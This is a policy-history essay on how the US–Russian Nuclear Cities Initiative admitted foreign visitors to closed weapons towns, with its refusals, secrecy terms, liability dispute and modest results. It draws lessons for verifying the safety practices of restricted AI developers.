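# The Nuclear Cities Initiative as a model for supervised foreign access to restricted AI sites

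## Closed nuclear cities, closed AI sites and what a visit could prove

A closed city is a town built around a secret facility, which outsiders may enter only with official permission. The Soviet Union built dozens of them in the two decades after the Second World War, and Russia still has ten that do nuclear work. In the 1990s American specialists began working inside some of these ten, with the Russian authorities' consent and under their supervision. The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence now run closed sites too, mostly for commercial reasons and sometimes for military ones. Outsiders have good reason to ask whether these companies handle dangerous systems carefully. Could an arrangement like the Russian one let a foreign visitor confirm that they do, without revealing the secrets the site is closed to protect?

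On 23 February 1992 Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, landed with five other American weapons scientists at Sarov, a city that the Soviet government had removed from its maps. Hecker recalls in *A visit to Russia's secret nuclear labs* that Yuli Khariton, the scientific leader of the Soviet bomb programme and by then almost 88, had waited in a cold wind to greet them. The Russians described their fundamental research, led tours of their experimental facilities and proposed joint work. Hecker was impressed by the scientists and found their attention to the safety of nuclear weapons "reassuring". But they could hardly show their warhead designs to the head of a rival laboratory, so he had to judge their care from what they chose to show him.

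An AI specialist visiting a foreign developer could be in a position like Hecker's. The company might want to prove that it tests every model before its own staff use it, without revealing how it trained the models or exactly how good they are.

### The ten nuclear cities

Prisoners from the Gulag labour camps built most of the closed cities, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017). Sarov began in April 1946 as a bomb laboratory on the site of a former monastery. The authorities first named it Arzamas-60, because it lay 60 kilometres from the city of Arzamas, then changed the number to 16 in case the 60 revealed its location. They did not trust typists, so scientists wrote their reports by hand and used "zero points" as code for neutrons. In return for living behind barbed wire, residents got better housing, food and health care than other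 Soviet citizens.

That bargain helps explain why the cities stayed closed after 1991. In Ozersk, home of a plutonium plant, the government polled residents in 1989 and 1999 on whether to open the city, and both times they voted to keep it closed. Half of the nuclear scientists said they would leave if it opened. The larger reason is that Russia kept its nuclear weapons, and these cities held the institutes that designed them and the plants that made them. Sarov had both a design institute and a warhead assembly plant.

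Russia risked losing nuclear material and scientists as well as weapon designs. Sokova's *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities* describes late wages, strikes, attempted thefts and departing scientists during the 1990s in these towns, which had 600,000 residents and workers. The Moscow Times reported in *Security Falters in Decaying Atomic City* that in 1994 guards at Sarov caught two men trying to steal 9.5 kilograms of low-grade uranium. A European safeguards official said in the same weeks that six grams of very pure plutonium seized in Germany might have come from the city, but the deputy mayor saw no need for extra security.

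The US government feared the same losses. Hecker had tried for some time to get permission for the Sarov trip, with little success until President George H. W. Bush began to worry that unpaid Soviet scientists would take their knowledge abroad. So host and visitor both wanted the materials and the people to stay where they were. AI differs in this respect, because a rival developer would gladly hire the other side's staff.

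The cities have stayed closed through all of this. *Russia's Closed Cities as Tourist Destinations* (Aftergood, 2011) cited a count of 42 closed towns from the Russian edition of Forbes. Forbes noted that passes went most readily to people with relatives or a job inside, and that desperate people looked for holes in the fence. By January 2021 there were 38 closed towns, including the ten nuclear ones, according to Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia*. Accounts differ on whether foreigners can enter. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says they are "strictly forbidden", while a description of Sarov on iNaturalist, a website for recording wildlife, says business visitors hand over their passports, phones and cameras at the facility. Both are probably right, in that foreigners are generally banned but some get permits.

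The Nuclear Cities Initiative made such exceptions part of a government programme. The American energy secretary and the Russian minister of atomic energy signed it in September 1998. It was meant to create civilian jobs in the ten cities and so help Russia shrink its weapons complex. It started in Sarov, Snezhinsk and Zheleznogorsk, which American participants needed Russian permission to visit.

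### What an AI developer keeps closed

The closest equivalent to a warhead design at an AI company is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The next closest is the training methods, meaning the data, the amount of computing and the many small techniques that make one developer's model better than another's.

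Researchers have tried to measure how little of this reaches the public. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies large AI models, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 41, down 17 points in a year. Part of the fall comes from stricter indicators, so it overstates how much less open companies have become. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, and stricter indicators are a less convincing explanation for those zeros.

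Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources. An unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents. Outsiders can test public models remotely, but they would need access to the developers' sites to test the models that most worry the developers' own employees.

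Companies also withhold test results, partly for legitimate reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and that other details, such as those about computing and training, are commercially sensitive. The company gives both as reasons for showing selected evaluators information it will not publish.

A developer that builds a system for an army or an intelligence service must follow the customer's secrecy rules as well as its own, and it cannot waive the customer's rules for a visitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that a checking scheme must protect state secrets as well as corporate property. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, since many forms of checking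 need deep access to the data centre. Sarov, with so much inside one fence, is an example of the layout to avoid.

A restricted AI developer is one whose premises, systems or staff are closed to outsiders for military, state-secrecy or commercial reasons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all qualify. So do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which scored only 32 and 26 on the Stanford index, although they publish the weights of models that anyone can download. Outsiders can use published weights to examine the finished model, but they can't learn from them what the company tested, what it found or what it has not released.

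An AI site can be restricted in this sense whether or not its operator is on a trade blacklist. The United States government's Entity List, for example, names foreign organisations to which exporters may not send certain goods without a licence. A company on the list might publish more about its models than one that is not. The list could still create a legal obstacle for a visitor, regardless of what the host is hiding, because an American inspector might need a licence to bring measuring equipment to a listed company.

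### Aid, confidence-building and verification

People let outsiders into secret sites for different purposes, and it is easy to cite success at one purpose as evidence of success at another.

Aid is the simplest case. After the Soviet collapse, Western governments worried about scientists who had rare skills but were not being paid. One result was the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which employed many former weapons scientists on civilian research. Such a programme succeeds if people take the work and stay in it, even if a nearby weapons plant keeps operating as before.

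Confidence-building is meant to reduce suspicion. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists together measured the force of nuclear explosions at test sites in Nevada and Kazakhstan. The official purpose was to settle how each country would check the other's compliance with a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. They succeeded, and the treaty came into force in 1990. But Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team, thought the main result was getting to know the American physicists, and Hecker agrees. The visits to Sarov and Snezhinsk grew out of those acquaintances, and the cooperation that followed lasted nearly 25 years. It all but ended when relations between the two governments soured. Hecker and Mikhailov were hardly neutral judges of a collaboration they had helped build, but its length is some evidence for their view.

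Verifying a statement requires evidence that could have shown it to be false. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, governments must declare the industrial plants that handle certain chemicals, and international inspectors visit some of the plants to check the declarations. DESNZ, the British energy department, which explains the system to British companies, calls this verification process a confidence-building measure. It may well be one, since a declaration that survives inspection ought to make other governments less suspicious. But confidence can also grow without verification, because two laboratories can get on well for years without either checking any of the other's claims.

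If a foreign specialist spends a useful month at an AI company, working with its staff on a shared safety problem, the visit may build confidence. But it provides no evidence of whether the company tests its models before using them, unless the specialist asks to see the tests and the company cannot choose which ones to show.

### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention also contains the most explicit rules for inspecting a site that holds secrets unrelated to the inspection. Under these rules, known as managed access, the host may cover, exclude or limit what the inspector sees, but must still help to answer the inspector's question. The rules are in the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, in the part on challenge inspections, which one member state can demand when it suspects another of cheating.

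The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. No citizen of the accusing or accused state may serve on the team. The host briefs the inspectors and points out whatever it considers sensitive and unrelated to the accusation. Within 108 hours of the team's arrival, it must let them inside the perimeter, where the two sides negotiate access place by place. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present, so that a sample does not reveal a commercial recipe. If a site has many sensitive buildings, the host may ask the inspectors to pick a certain number at random to inspect. In exceptional cases, it may admit only one inspector to a room.

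Each of these rights comes with a duty. Where the host gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the concern by other means, such as lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use secrecy to hide a breach of the treaty. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive method they find acceptable, and they may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

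The bargain looks sensible on paper, but nobody knows how well it would work under pressure, because by 2021 no state had requested a challenge inspection. Some of it would also be less effective at an AI site. The treaty has inspectors log and photograph vehicles at the exits so that the host cannot drive evidence away while the two sides argue about the perimeter, but the host could send a model out over a network.

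The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host protect information "not related to chemical weapons". This works because a site's other secrets are usually separate from what inspectors need to check. If there is a jet engine in the next building, the host can cover it with a sheet without hiding anything the inspectors need to see. But at an AI site, the information the host wants to protect may be exactly what the visitor came to ask about.

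### When evidence of safety reveals capability

A safety practice is a step a developer takes to limit risk, such as testing a model before use, monitoring it or guarding its weights. A secret capability is something a system can do, or the method used to achieve it, that the developer wants to keep from rivals. Some safety practices are easy to show without revealing much. For example, a visitor can see how many people must approve a transfer of the weights without learning anything about what the model can do.

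A dangerous-capability test is much harder to verify. Suppose that a developer promises to check whether each new model can speed up AI research, and to add safeguards if the result passes some threshold. A dated log would show a visitor whether the test took place before staff began to use the model, while revealing little else. But if the visitor also asks whether the result fell below the threshold, even a "yes" reveals something about the model, and a few such answers can reveal a lot. If scores run from 0 to 100 and the visitor may choose a new threshold each time, seven yes-or-no answers are enough to determine the score to within one point, since each answer halves the range.

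A low score means little if the test was weak. To judge the test, a visitor needs to know which tasks the developer set, what tools the model had and how hard the staff tried to get its best performance. These details show whether the safety practice is sound, but they also come close to describing how to make AI do AI research, which is among the things a developer least wants a competitor to read.

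METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has had extensive access to Anthropic's internal information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to take out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is believable but awkward for outsiders, because the best evidence on whether AI was dangerously speeding up Anthropic's research could also help other developers speed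 up theirs. The public received METR's verdict and a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

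## The Nuclear Cities Initiative: how foreigners were admitted

The American officials who set up the Nuclear Cities Initiative (NCI) asked Russia to prove very little, so they mostly avoided the conflict between evidence and secrecy. They wanted to create jobs, and for that they needed to get people into the cities. The programme is useful here mainly as a record of how a suspicious host admitted foreigners over several years, and of what kept some of them out.

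### What the two governments agreed

The idea for the initiative came from a nongovernmental group, the Russian-American Nuclear Security Advisory Council, which proposed in September 1997 that the two countries help the closed cities start self-supporting businesses, as Sokova recounts. The US Department of Energy, which owns the American nuclear weapons laboratories, soon entered talks with Minatom, the Russian Ministry of Atomic Energy, which ran the nuclear facilities in the closed cities. The energy secretary, Bill Richardson, and his Russian counterpart, Yevgeny Adamov, signed the agreement in Vienna on 22 September 1998, according to the department's *Richardson and Adamov Reach Agreement on Nuclear Cities* (1998).

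Article 1 of the US Department of Energy's *Agreement on the Nuclear Cities Initiative* is clear about jobs for displaced workers but vague about shrinking the weapons complex. Russia did not commit to closing any plants. The closest thing to a promise is a statement that the cooperation would be in keeping with the two countries' disarmament efforts.

The United States could inspect only the use of its own aid. Until three years after the agreement ended, its representatives could give notice and audit the use of American money and equipment at places both sides had agreed on. They could check whether a computer bought with American money was still in the computing centre, but they had no right to check whether the weapons complex was shrinking or whether a nearby plant was still assembling warheads.

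The three pilot cities were Sarov and Snezhinsk, which designed nuclear weapons, and Zheleznogorsk, which had produced plutonium for them. A Joint Steering Committee of senior American and Russian officials met twice a year to review projects and settle disputes. Its decisions required unanimous consent, so either government could block them. Russia also controlled how far the programme spread. When the Americans wanted to start work at a warhead plant in a fourth city, Zarechny, Russia told them to succeed first at Avangard, the warhead plant in Sarov.

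Several terms of the agreement protected secrets. The two sides would exchange only unclassified information. If some of it was still sensitive, the sender had to mark it, and the recipient had to limit the number of people who saw it and get written consent before passing it on. The most important protection was the definition of a "nuclear city", which covered the closed town but not "the territory of the enterprise itself", meaning the nuclear weapons institute.

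### From application to entry

The fullest account of how foreigners were admitted is *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which investigates government spending for the US Congress. Visitors had to apply for a permit at least 45 days before arriving, and the Russian government did not always grant one.

The agreement required Minatom to assist, within Russian law, with "timely access" to the cities and the project sites. This was much weaker than a right to enter. The agreement set no deadline for a decision and did not require Russia to explain a refusal. Access also depended on other Russian bodies. Widener (2001), in *Nuclear Cities Face Uncertainty*, reported that the federal security service, the successor to the KGB, and the cities themselves were tightening access after a decade of relative openness. Researchers from American laboratories who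 had been visiting for nearly ten years were having trouble getting in.

A visitor with a permit could enter the municipal area, which contained the homes, schools, shops and any new civilian businesses. The weapons institutes and plants lay behind a second fence. As Ball (2001) notes in *Accessing the Inaccessible*, the United States once had closed cities too, but it eventually opened towns such as Los Alamos and kept only the laboratories closed. Russia kept both the towns and the weapons sites closed. Ball, who worked at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory that ran many of the projects, was arguing for easier access, but she wrote that the programme did not seek routine access to classified areas.

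The congressional auditors met both fences themselves. In September 2000 they got into Sarov, where they visited a new computing centre, talked to weapons scientists who worked there part-time and met the deputy mayor. They also asked to see Avangard, and the Russians turned them down. (Widener wrote that the auditors had not got into any closed city, but GAO describes the visit in its own report.)

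At Avangard, the Russians eventually let foreign business in by moving the inner fence. According to *Nuclear Cities Initiative* (Pomeroy 2002), a Department of Energy official's account, the plant's own staff removed sensitive materials and equipment from six buildings under a contract with the programme. They then moved the high-security fence so that the buildings, with 20,000 square metres of floor space, stood outside it in a commercial zone with ordinary industrial security. A Western company planned to make kidney dialysis equipment there. Ball reports that the concrete barrier moved back more than a mile.

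This arrangement is attractive to a host because no foreigner enters a secret area. An AI developer could do something similar by copying its safety records to a separate room, away from the model weights and the training code. But the Russians decided what to remove from the building before the visitors arrived. That matters to an inspector, who would want to know what had been there, though not to someone who wants to make dialysis equipment.

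The 45 days' notice raises a similar problem. Company representatives told GAO that the wait would seriously harm their business in the cities, and Ball gives the example of a production line that breaks down while the engineer waits for a permit. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which ran a small loan programme in the three cities, had to train people outside them because its consultants could not easily get in. An inspector could tolerate the delay, but the host could use it to prepare. In 45 days, a developer could run a test that it had skipped or rewrite the record of one that went badly. The minimum notice for a chemical weapons challenge inspection is 12 hours.

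### The 25 refusals

The Department of Energy gave the auditors a list of 25 occasions, from the spring of 1999 to February 2001, on which Russia had refused a request to visit one or more of the three cities. GAO printed the list in full. Those refused included a US senator, a member of the House of Representatives, embassy officials, journalists, a university professor and a company representative. Russia also refused the commander-in-chief of US Strategic Command, who was responsible for American nuclear forces and wanted to see the city where Russia designed its warheads.

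Most of the refusals were more ordinary. At least 16 of the 25 involved staff of the American national laboratories, who managed most of the projects. Twelve refusals were for visits to Zheleznogorsk, eight to Sarov and six to Snezhinsk, counting one request for two cities under both. If Russia had been refusing people only to protect its most sensitive secrets, one might expect Sarov and Snezhinsk, the two warhead design cities, to have had the most refusals. But Americans may have made more requests to visit Zheleznogorsk.

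Department officials told the auditors that Russia had rejected some requests more than once but had later approved a significant number. A Minatom official said that the Americans were greatly exaggerating the problem, since "hundreds" of officials had visited Russia for the programme. That many may well have visited Russia, but a visit did not necessarily include entering a closed city. The auditors, for example, met the representatives of Snezhinsk in Moscow.

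Neither side seems to have produced the total number of requests, which would settle the argument. Twenty-five refusals out of 50 requests would suggest that Russia was obstructing the programme, while 25 out of 500 would be a remarkably low refusal rate for towns that build nuclear weapons. Anyone who sets up a permit system for AI sites should record every application and its outcome from the start, so that both sides have the same figures if they disagree about access.

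Even a few refusals could do damage if they came at the wrong moment. In November 2000 a Joint Steering Committee meeting was cancelled because of complications over a request for access, and the programme's American director considered the cancellation a major setback. The cause may have been Russia's decision to keep senior Department of Energy managers out of Snezhinsk that month. The committee was supposed to resolve disagreements between the two governments, so the disagreement about access stopped the meeting at which they could have discussed it. A permit system needs an appeal process that people can use without a permit.

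Some refusals may have had little to do with secrets. One project explored whether farmers around Zheleznogorsk could grow canola for oil. The weapons institute liked the idea, but the mayor preferred barley, which could feed livestock and bring the city tax revenue from beer and vodka. When the American laboratory official in charge tried to promote the project, she could not get permission to enter the city. GAO mentions no security reason for this. Elsewhere in the audit, a Minatom official says that access would improve as more of the programme's money reached the cities, which suggests that at least some Russians saw entry as something they could trade.

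This makes refusals hard to interpret. If an AI developer turned an assessor away, outsiders might suspect that it was hiding a dangerous model. The developer might instead be protecting a trade secret or bargaining for something, or a manager might dislike the project. The Russian list gives no reasons, so readers can't use it to tell these explanations apart.

### The same equipment under two programmes

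The Department of Energy had set aside $120,000 to modernise optical fibre production in Snezhinsk, but it cancelled the project after the Russians refused to let an official from an American national laboratory see equipment that the project might use. The equipment was inside the weapons institute. GAO found that the Russians had let the same official see the same equipment two years earlier, when he visited under another American programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP).

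IPP and NCI both paid weapons scientists to do civilian work. The Department of Energy ran them from adjoining offices, and some of the same staff handled travel for both. But IPP, the older programme, tried to find commercial uses for technology inside the weapons institutes, while NCI worked only in the municipal areas. The Russians therefore considered visits to the institutes part of IPP's work, but thought an NCI visitor who asked to enter one was going beyond what the two governments had agreed.

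The sponsor may have mattered as well as the wording. An institute that showed its equipment to an IPP visitor stood to gain a research contract, so its managers had a reason to help the visitor get in. Under NCI, much of the money went to projects for the wider city, such as the loan programme, which managers at the Sarov institute said they had never asked for. They had less to gain from NCI visitors, and perhaps less reason to argue with the security service for one.

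The official might have been refused the second time under either programme, because two years had passed since the first visit and Russia was tightening access in general. But the auditors also found a "strikingly different" level of access under the two programmes, and reported that Snezhinsk did not let American officials into its weapons institutes under NCI at all. The general tightening can hardly explain a difference between two programmes that were running at the same time.

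Whatever the exact causes, the Russians could not have been hiding the equipment's appearance from a man who had already seen it. Access depended on who had sent the visitor and why, as well as on how secret the object was. An AI developer might likewise show a test log to a university researcher co-writing a paper with it, then refuse to show the same log to an inspector from a foreign government. The refusal would not prove that the log was secret, and the inspector would not gain a right to see it because the researcher had seen it.

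The boundary between town and institute also caused trouble because the two governments drew it before they knew what the work would require. Another project was meant to expand mercury lamp recycling in Zheleznogorsk, but the recycling technology was in the restricted part of the city. Minatom would not bring it out and the Americans could not go in, so the department cancelled the project after spending $2,000 of its $250,000 budget. If the negotiators had listed the equipment each project needed before approving it, they would have found the problem sooner and spent less.

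### What each side feared

Some Russian officials believed that the programme was a way for the United States to get weapons data. Minatom's first deputy minister, who disagreed with them, told the auditors that slow progress was strengthening those officials' case. Their worry was understandable, because many of the Americans who wanted to visit came from the laboratories that had designed the American nuclear arsenal. Ball calls these laboratories "a perfect starting point" because their scientists had spent a decade getting to know the Russians, but those contacts might have worried a security officer.

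The Russians also thought that too many people were visiting too often, according to Ball, and Minatom limited both the size and the number of visits. Ministry officials complained to Widener of "nuclear tourism". Visitors could still fall under suspicion after getting a permit, at least in later years. Felton, an American businessman with a project in Snezhinsk, told Slate (*Who Moved My Nuke?*) that security service officers had "interrogated me for hours, thinking I was a spy".

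The Americans did learn things about the cities that were hard to find elsewhere. Rumyantsev and Kholodov (2003), in *Conversion Challenges in Russian Nuclear Cities*, could find no official Russian statistics on the closed cities, although they ran a business centre in one of them, Snezhinsk. They considered NCI's figures the most relevant available and printed them in a table, which lists, for example, 48,000 residents and 9,500 Minatom workers for Snezhinsk. These figures would not help anyone build a bomb, but in trying to create jobs the programme had produced a workforce profile of the entire Russian nuclear weapons complex. The Russians were therefore right to think that visitors would learn more than their project required.

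The US Congress had the opposite worry, that American money would improve Russian weapons. In October 2000 it wrote conditions into law, now in the US Code under the title *Nuclear Cities Initiative*. Congress authorised $30 million for the following year, but the Department of Energy could spend only $8.75 million of it until it had set up a review of every project. The review had to ensure that no project would strengthen Russia's military or its weapons of mass destruction, and that nobody would divert a project's products to military use. Each project also had to be commercially viable and have a partner from business or the nonprofit sector.

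The department already had a formal review process, but its officials admitted to GAO that they had applied it in an "ad-hoc" way, and they had no documents showing how projects had passed through it. They had approved some projects without a full review because they wanted to start quickly and engage the Russians. In January 2001 the department issued new rules requiring its own staff and other government agencies to examine each proposal for possible military uses.

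A review of this kind can stop a project that is obviously useful for weapons, but it is much less able to control what people learn. According to Russian officials, most of the scientists the programme paid were still working on weapons too. Scientists at the Sarov computing centre practised computer modelling for civilian customers and then went back to the weapons institute, where no American on the programme could follow them. Congress had demanded an assurance about Russian weapons work, but the agreement gave the department no way to observe that work.

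Congress also tried to get a commitment that the negotiators had not obtained in 1998. It could not add an obligation to the agreement Russia had already signed, but it could withhold American money. The department could not spend more than $17.5 million until it produced a written agreement in which Russia committed to closing some of its warhead assembly and disassembly facilities within five years. Sokova notes that the two governments had not completed one as of October 2001.

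### How the initiative ended

The agreement was to last five years, until September 2003, and the two governments could extend it only if both consented in writing. They did not extend it because they disagreed over liability, meaning who would pay if something went wrong.

Under the 1998 terms, Russia could not sue the US government, its staff or its contractors for damage to Russian state property, and had to defend and compensate them if anyone else sued. The only exception was for claims against individuals over "premeditated damage or injury".

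By 2003 the American government wanted stronger protection from liability. Kucia's *Liability Concerns Jeopardize Renewal of Nonproliferation Programs* explained that the model was a 1992 agreement covering the Defense Department's work on dismantling Soviet weapons. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, reported in 2005 that the 1992 terms held Russia fully responsible for nuclear accidents at its facilities, even if someone had caused them deliberately. Russia refused to accept such broad responsibility. The Russian parliament had never approved the 1992 terms, so the two governments were applying them only provisionally.

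The United States announced its position on 22 July 2003 in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Abraham Proposes Continuing Defense Conversion Projects In Russian Closed Cities*. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham had told his Russian counterpart that the United States could not renew the agreement until Russia approved better legal protection for American workers and companies. But he proposed that current projects continue under a clause in the 1998 agreement that allowed the two sides to finish work already under way. IPP could continue as before because it operated under separate agreements.

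Secrecy does not seem to have been the obstacle. Five days earlier, the two governments had signed arrangements for Americans to enter Seversk and Zheleznogorsk to help shut down plutonium reactors, according to the US Department of Energy's *U.S. – Russia Agree To Open Doors To Closed Russian Nuclear Cities* (2003). Zheleznogorsk was the pilot city with the most refusals on the list, yet Russia was willing to admit Americans there for a purpose it accepted, in the same week that lawyers were ending NCI. An agreement to let foreigners into an AI developer's offices would face the same legal question, because a careless visitor could leak the weights of a model that was very expensive to train.

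On 19 September the two energy ministers signed a protocol that allowed existing projects to continue but no new ones to begin. The agreement lapsed three days later, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Cities Program Ends* (2003) reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons in Russia* (2003) had predicted in August that work would stop by the end of the year without a new agreement. The protocol gave the projects three more years, until 22 September 2006. By then the Department of Energy had folded what remained of the programme into a broader one.

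That same month, the United States and Russia settled the liability dispute for their joint work on surplus plutonium, and said the compromise would apply to future programmes too. The settlement came too late for NCI, and by then neither government was pressing hard to revive it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Program Expires* quotes Kenneth Luongo, a former American official, who saw the end of the programme as a sign that nuclear cooperation was in decline. In 1998 guards at nuclear sites were leaving their posts to look for food in the woods, and Russia had good reason to put up with foreign visitors who brought money. By 2006 the Russian economy was booming, and some Russian officials said they no longer needed American help to keep people in the closed cities employed.

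## What the joint work in the nuclear cities produced

By December 2000, a little over two years after the two ministers signed the agreement, the Nuclear Cities Initiative had spent $15.9 million. GAO reviewed all of the initiative's 26 projects and found limited success in creating jobs or shrinking the weapons complex. In two projects, both in Sarov, the Russians changed a weapons site in a way that American visitors could see.

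### Sixteen computers

The Open Computing Center in Sarov was set up to resolve a breach of American export law. A Western manufacturer had illegally sold Russia 16 high-speed computers, which ended up in the Sarov weapons institute. The ministry, Minatom, agreed to dismantle the machines and move them to a new civilian centre in the town, and in exchange the US Department of Energy would help pay for the centre. The terms were generous to Russia, but the United States had little practical way to recover the computers.

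In 1999 Dale Nielsen of the Livermore laboratory and Jim Toevs of Los Alamos confirmed in a two-page report for the US Department of Commerce that the IBM computers had left the institute's classified areas, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Experts*. This confirmation allowed the Sarov centre to go ahead as the initiative's first project in the city.

This is the programme's clearest example of verification, and it was unusually easy. The Russian statement concerned 16 known computers, so in principle the Americans only had to find all 16 in the new building and did not need to enter the old one. They also could not learn anything about warhead design from the computers' location.

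The report could not establish whether the institute had other fast computers. Moving the machines also did not undo any calculations that the weapons designers had already run on them. Similarly, if a military AI laboratory gave up a set of smuggled chips, an inspector could count them, but the laboratory would keep any model it had trained on them.

The staff were harder to separate from the weapons institute than the computers, because the part-time employees still did weapons work there. At the centre, they did research for Los Alamos on computer models of oil and gas, the strength of materials and biological molecules. A Los Alamos official told GAO that the laboratory had not benefited directly from this research, but that it improved the employees' computing skills and made them more attractive to Western businesses. The improved skills presumably also made them more useful to the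 weapons institute.

The centre found some customers. An international bank paid for a trial of electronic banking software. An American engineering software company tried out four of the scientists on test problems while the programme paid their salaries, and it signed a commercial contract in March 2001. The director hoped the centre would support itself within seven years, and the Department of Energy thought it could employ more than 500 people by 2005.

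### A dialysis factory at Avangard

The department was proudest of its work at Avangard, the Sarov warhead plant that moved its inner fence to put several assembly buildings in a commercial zone. Avangard had a stronger case for converting to civilian work than most plants, because it had been designing kidney dialysis machines for ten years and had made three versions. Livermore signed the first contract in March 2000 with a new foundation Avangard had set up to deal with Western customers (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2000). The foundation was to open its books so the Americans could see where their money went.

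The Western partner was Fresenius Medical Care, the world's largest dialysis company. In August 2000 the American energy secretary and the Russian atomic energy minister attended a ceremony in Sarov to announce the planned joint venture. The venture would cost about $8 million and have two assembly lines running by the end of 2002, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Nuclear Cities Initiative Connects Dialysis Provider with Russian Plant* (2000). Avangard's director, Yuri Zavalishin, said the partnership would let the plant "open our gates" and show outsiders what its staff could do.

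The schedule then became more ambitious before it slipped. In January 2001 a company official told GAO that he was optimistic about starting production by the end of that year, with about 150 full-time workers from the warhead assembly lines and perhaps 1,000 eventually. The partners did not sign the joint venture agreement until September. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that ran the initiative, announced in *Joint Venture Established Between Russian Weapons Plant And the Largest Dialysis Provider* (2001) that they now expected the production lines to be running by the end of 2003. Earlier in 2001, Widener had prematurely reported that a dialysis equipment maker had already moved in.

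There seems to be no public record that the factory ever made anything. The department's April 2005 summary of the initiative's achievements, which appears in the National Research Council's *Innovating for Profit in Russia* (2006), lists moved fences, renovated buildings, new utilities and business training, but no dialysis factory. The department had publicised the project eagerly in 2000 and 2001, and a working medical factory inside a former warhead plant would have been the best item on the list, so the omission suggests, but does not prove, that production never started.

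It is also unclear how much the project did to end warhead work at Avangard. The Arms Control Association reported in 2006 that the initiative had helped to close one of the largest Soviet warhead factories, in Sarov, and turn it into a computer centre. This account seems to mix up two projects, since the computer centre was in an office building and the Avangard buildings were for dialysis equipment. Even if Avangard stopped making warheads, the Americans may not deserve much credit, because Russia was already planning to shut three of its six assembly plants by 2005.

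Because of the new fence, visitors could walk through rooms where Russians had once assembled warheads and see that assembly there had stopped. But they could not tell whether the plant was making fewer warheads or had just moved the work to another building behind the fence.

### Money and jobs

About 70 percent of the $15.9 million stayed in the United States. Nearly all of that share went to the American national laboratories, which spent more of it on overhead than on labour. Some of them charged a fee for arranging travel. At the Savannah River site, overhead normally took about 37 percent of contracts, but an official there got the rate for Russian work down to 11 percent, so the rates were evidently negotiable to some extent.

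The Department of Energy described the laboratories' spending as start-up costs. Minatom's first deputy minister had expected about 65 percent of the money to reach Russia and wanted to know what had happened to it. The department would have struggled to tell him, because the laboratories had no standard way to record spending by country until GAO's auditors helped design one. Congress told the department to spend no more than 49 percent of the following year's money in the United States.

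The projects employed about 370 people, most of them part-time, and the computing centre in Sarov accounted for about 40 percent of the work. Russian officials said that the nuclear cities needed 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs over the next several years, so the programme supplied about 1 percent of them. It spent about $43,000 per person employed. According to Widener, an average warhead assembly worker earned $56 a month at the time, so $43,000 would have paid one for more than 60 years. The comparison is a little unfair because the money also bought computers and paid for studies, but the Russians' annoyance was understandable.

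About half of the projects paid for things like school exchanges, medical equipment and a small loan programme, and were not meant to create jobs for weapons scientists. By February 2001 the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development had made 279 loans in the three cities, averaging $3,879 each, mostly to shops and other traders. The first deputy minister said that butcher shops and flower shops were good but would not make weapons scientists self-sufficient. Eight other projects were supposed to start lasting businesses, and only one of them had created any jobs. Six employees of the Snezhinsk weapons institute had left to sell and service barcode equipment.

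The Department of Energy accepted GAO's recommendations but objected to using jobs as the main measure of success. It said the programme was also supposed to shrink the weapons complex, by building a more varied economy that would eventually draw scientists out of weapons work. It added that better city services might help attract investors and that the programme was less than two and a half years old. GAO replied that the stated purpose of the 1998 agreement was to provide jobs for displaced workers and that the Russians judged the programme by that standard. None of the company representatives GAO had interviewed said that better city services would make them more likely to invest.

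The department's objection was reasonable, because a city can gain 500 part-time programmers without closing a warhead assembly line. But the department had no better measure. It had not set targets for how much of the complex should close or by when, had no right to inspect the parts that stayed open, and had not even agreed with Minatom on how many scientists it would help.

The later figures show better results but are less reliable. The Arms Control Association put the total at about 1,600 jobs by 2006, or 3 to 5 percent of what Russia had said it needed. It did not say how many were part-time, and the department's own 2005 summary gave no job figures. By then, GAO's auditors were relying partly on the programme's own account. They recorded that the department had carried out GAO's recommendation to cut laboratory costs, and cited George Pomeroy, a senior adviser to the initiative, as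 their source.

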